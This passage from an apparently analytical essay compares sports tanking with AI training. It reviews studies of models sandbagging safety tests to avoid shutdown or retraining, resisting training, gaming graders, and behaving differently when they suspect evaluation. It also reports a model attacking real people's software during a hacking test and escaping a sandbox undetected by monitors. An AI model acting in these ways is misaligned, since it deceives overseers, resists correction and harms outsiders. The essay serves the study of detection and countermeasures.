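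Models also found it harder to resist training when each problem had many test cases and the score counted how many passed. Different attempts passed different cases, so one attempt usually did a little better than the rest, and training could build on it. A developer can often make a score more fine-grained in this way without knowing whether a model is holding back.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models would do this without special training. They told each model that its developer would shut it down or retrain it if it showed a dangerous ability, and they varied how much else the prompt explained. When the prompt explained little, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. When the prompt supplied a complete strategy, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet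 4.5. Much of this drop could have come from the models following instructions.

Another version of the experiment is harder to explain that way. The prompt was neutral, and the models had to find information about their training in files. Even when the files contained the least information, a judging model classified 17.9% of 240 attempts by 12 models as exploration hacking. With the most information, the rate was 23.3%. Jang and colleagues conclude that models can reason about resisting training but usually don't act on it. That fits most of their results, but 17.9% is not negligible. The figure does depend on how accurately the judge identified each model's motives. The test also lasted only one session, while real resistance would require a model to hold back throughout training.

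### Changing what a low score achieves

Banchio and Munro proved that, under their conditions, only a draft lottery with equal odds is safe from tanking. The AI equivalent would be to treat a model the same whatever its score. In the experiment by Haroen and colleagues, underperformance fell to zero when no note mentioned a consequence. But developers run these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they can't ignore the results completely.

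Developers can make safeguards depend less on small differences in score. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, was below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it wasn't certain and kept the previous model's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't present this as a defence against sandbagging, but a model gains less by scoring just below a threshold if the safeguards stay in place.

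Simply telling a model that its score has no consequences may not work. In another experiment by Haroen and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant with a hidden goal of selling subscriptions. When a notice said that nobody was monitoring the conversation, the model withheld bad news from the customer only 11% of the time. After training on documents that supported the notice, it withheld bad news 90% of the time. A model that suspects a trick may similarly distrust a promise that its score doesn't matter.

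#### Judging a longer record

A developer could also compare a model's test results with its other work. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a certain kind of question right but answers only 10 out of 20 correctly in a safety test. That result is about 27,000 times as likely at a 50% success rate as at 90%. This would be strong evidence that something had changed, but the cause could be refusals or an unfamiliar format rather than the model scoring low on purpose.

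*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) mentions a similar 2025 proposal by Dyer and colleagues to detect sandbagging from sequences of behaviour, which nobody had tested on real models. It also cites a finding that leading models could sandbag undetected by a monitor of their reasoning between 16% and 36% of the time, which is a good reason to check results as well as reasoning.

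To avoid detection by this method, a model would also have to do its ordinary work badly, and it would lose more that way than from one low score. But if the consequence itself depended on the whole record, the model would have a reason to underperform on every task. Highley and colleagues make the same objection to the WNBA's two-season lottery.

#### Training the ability back

The most successful approach so far is to train a model on the task after a low score and then test it again. Suppose this reveals the hidden ability with probability $e$. The model then avoids the consequence only if the training fails, so trying its best in the first test serves its goal if

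$$B(h) - B(t) \;\geq\; (1-e)\,C.$$

In the example with the severe consequence, the left-hand side is 8 and $C$ is 30, so sandbagging is no longer worthwhile once $e$ reaches about 73%.

Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks did not, nor did training the models not to refuse. Jang and colleagues got similar results with the models that had resisted reinforcement learning. After about 100 steps of training on correct examples, even the most resistant model solved coding problems as well as it did outside apparent safety tests. Demonstrations avoid the problem of exploration because the model doesn't have to find the right answer itself. The examples in Jang's experiment came from a smaller model and were filtered for quality, so a developer may not need a stronger model to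 produce them.

Training on demonstrations sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for identifying sandbaggers, but it matters less for a safety test, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend the training as a short-term precaution, whether or not a developer suspects sandbagging.

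The models in both studies underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that developed its own reasons for sandbagging might be harder to restore. A developer also needs at least one correct answer to show the model, which may be hard to get for open-ended tasks or for abilities that no person or trusted model has.

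## Does a trained model act like a team that has read the rules?

A model can have its own reasons for scoring low only if training has given it aims. The theorems about sport never have to explain where aims come from. They belong to mechanism design, which takes what people want as given. The theory assumes three things about each participant:

1. Its wants are fixed, so the rule cannot change them.
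2. It knows the rule.
3. It does whatever serves its wants best, given what it expects the others to do.

Real teams only roughly meet these assumptions. Grenada's players realised too late what Barbados was doing, and few athletes could do Sela and colleagues' calculation during a tournament. But a basketball team wants to win the title whatever the draft rules are, and its manager can read those rules.

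In reinforcement learning, the reward function helps form the model's wants, if it has any. Developers don't normally show the model the reward function. A score can change what a model does even if the model doesn't want the score or know it exists.

### A model may not want the reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that many people wrongly expect a well-trained model to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls a model a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. For example, a reward optimiser trained with rewards for eating pizza would give up the pizza to keep the reward. Turner doubts that training produces such models, because a reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it. A model that scored well because it liked pizza would end up liking pizza more.

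*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a model rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned the wrong goal. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the model learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the model often ran past it.

The comparison with sport fits this case poorly because the reward had no loophole. Nothing scored better than collecting the coin, but running right scored just as well during training. Banchio and Munro could assume that a team tries its best when it has nothing to gain either way. Developers have no equivalent assumption to rely on, because a model may not learn the intended goal when another goal earns the same reward.

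In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores. That still covers much of language model training, including GRPO. A bigger difficulty is that language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they could start pursuing reward early in that stage. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

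### Training favours high scores anyway

Incentive compatibility can matter in training even if no model wants reward. Let $p$ be the probability that a model cheats on a task, and let $r_c$ and $r_h$ be the average scores for cheating and for honest work. In an idealised version of training, each update changes the odds of cheating as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\eta (r_c - r_h)},$$

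where $\eta$ is the size of the updates. If cheating scores no better than honest work, the odds never rise. This is the same condition as incentive compatibility, but it doesn't depend on what the model wants or knows.

If cheating scores better, it becomes more common even if it starts out very rare. When each update multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1, a model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts will cheat half the time after 97 updates. A model that starts at once in a million needs 145 updates, and one that starts at zero stays there. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, because it sees only a sample of attempts and because strengthening one behaviour also changes others.

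*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a model's motives. It studies cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) also recommends the term for describing language models. To predict whether training will favour a pattern, Mallen and Shlegeris work out which actions it would cause and how much those actions would help it influence the model that people eventually use.

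Very different motives can pass this test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of model that would do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence over the finished model, or something that leads to it, such as a high score.
- A schemer wants something that this influence would let it achieve later.
- A kludge has a mixture of other motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

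A fitness-seeker is most like a team playing for a prize, while a kludge is more like a team whose habits happen to win matches. A developer could not tell them apart by their training scores. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that models that behave identically in training may behave very differently once people use them. It also says that this approach leaves out how a model's motives might change if it reflected on them.

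Incentive compatibility therefore helps predict which behaviour training will strengthen, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do when nobody is scoring it.

### Models that reason about graders

If a model had only learned habits, changing its beliefs about the grader would not change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

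The researchers then gave the models a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

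The late version usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a habit of finishing tasks can't explain its behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other authorities, the results changed much less during training. The models had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular. But the trend was weak or mixed on some tests, and these versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages may not apply to released models.

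Models can also learn to cheat without adapting much to the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's result is closer to what Turner would expect.

A model may also think about its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic, which found internal signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed a similar internal signal in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the model had been using its knowledge of the grader to score higher.

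Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. A judging model classified 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as ones where awareness of a test had influenced a significant choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether that awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

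peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one setting. When a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single added line in an artificial environment. It still suggests that a model's response to being watched can change between two closely related versions.

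Models can also misidentify the kind of test they are in. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* discusses a Google DeepMind study in which Gemini recognised that scenarios were artificial but did not reliably behave better. It behaved less ethically when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise.

The mistake can have consequences outside the test. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Unlike the badminton pairs in London, who knew which match they were playing and which opponents would come next, a model may have to guess whether its situation is real.

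In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, concluded from such behaviour that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's further point that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

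The experiments above support Christiano's description of training more strongly than the forecast of a takeover, which would also require models willing and able to act against people outside a test. Christiano does not think repairing rewards will be enough. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better graders will help only for the next few generations of models.

### Repetition, restraint and rule changes

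A fault rare enough for a sports organiser to tolerate can be serious in training, because a model makes a huge number of attempts while a team plays a decisive match only once. In Csató's simulation of World Cup qualifying, a team could have gained by losing in about 1.4% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one such opportunity in ten editions, or forty years, is about 13%. If a model tries an exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average, the chance that the exploit turns up in a million attempts is over 99.99%. Training can then make it more common.

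But Sealy needed only one attempt at the own goal for Barbados because he understood the rule. A model that can reason about graders has that advantage too, along with the many attempts it gets in training.

Pride, the crowd and the fear of punishment hold athletes back from exploiting faults in the rules. Mahrez scored for Algeria in stoppage time when a draw would have been enough. Such motives can make a small fault harmless, just as a team that places a little value on winning for its own sake would not lose on purpose for slightly better draft odds. The idealised version of training has no such motives, so cheating eventually spreads if it brings even a tiny advantage.

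Developers can add something similar, and often do, by penalising a model for moving too far from the version they started with. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, and $r_c$ and $r_h$ are the rewards for cheating and for honest work, the best policy multiplies the original odds of cheating by $e^{(r_c - r_h)/\beta}$. Suppose a model originally cheated once in 10,000 attempts and $\beta = 0.05$. If cheating scores 0.01 more than honest work, the rate rises only to about 1.2 in 10,000. If it scores 1 more, the model cheats almost every time. So if earlier training made cheating rare, the penalty can keep it rare when the fault in the reward is small, but not when it is large.

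Punishment depends on detection, which is getting harder. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes an AISI test of whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, even though this version had its safeguards turned off. These refusals also prevented escapes, but the 45% figure leaves them out. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew a monitor was reading it, which makes misconduct harder to spot.

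Leagues often have to wait until the next season to change a bad rule. Developers can test a reward before using it, but this advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who look for problems.

A rule change also affects teams and trained models differently. When the NBA announced its new lottery, managers could change their plans the same day. A model trained on a faulty reward may keep its habits after the developer fixes the reward, much as Cahyono's agents kept colluding after the incentive was gone, so the developer may also have to retrain the model. But if a model reasons about what the grader rewards, as the late version of o3 seemed to, new information alone might change its behaviour.

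A team's strength is also easier to judge than a model's. Everyone watching in London knew that the world champions could serve, while a developer may not know what a new model can do. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in AISI's tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. When ability is uncertain or changes this fast, deliberate underperformance is harder to recognise, so developers have more reason to remove the incentive for it. Unlike a league, though, developers can use retraining to reveal hidden ability.

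### How to test the comparison

Two claims need separate tests: that training favours whatever scores best, and that models work out for themselves what scores best.

To test the claim about training, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks and vary only the reward for cheating, from slightly less than honest work earns to much more. Incentive compatibility predicts that cheating will spread only when it earns more than honest work. The experiments in *hacktrace* fit this prediction, since cheating became rare only once the penalty was large enough. But researchers would have to keep measuring the reward for cheating throughout training, because Wong and colleagues' models learned to evade monitors that had seemed accurate at first. If cheating still spread when it earned less than honest work at every stage, incentive compatibility would be a poor guide to training.

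The claim that models work out the rules needs experiments in which knowledge and experience point in different directions.

| Experiment | If the model reasons from the rules | If it has only learned habits |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an exploit that the model would almost never find by chance | It uses the exploit | It does not |
| After training, truthfully tell the model that an exploit no longer earns a reward | It stops cheating immediately | It keeps cheating until further training |
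| Move the coin and tell the model that only the coin earns a reward | It goes to the coin | It still runs right |

The model would have to believe what the researchers told it, which is why Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of a note in the prompt. Describing an exploit could also make a model misbehave for other reasons, as it did in two of Golechha and colleagues' models. The experiment would therefore need a comparison group of models given a description of an exploit that earned no reward.

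The results would be most convincing if they held for released models on tasks that did not look like tests. When Højmark and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose between the grader's coding style and the user's, it treated the choice as a test and followed the user's.
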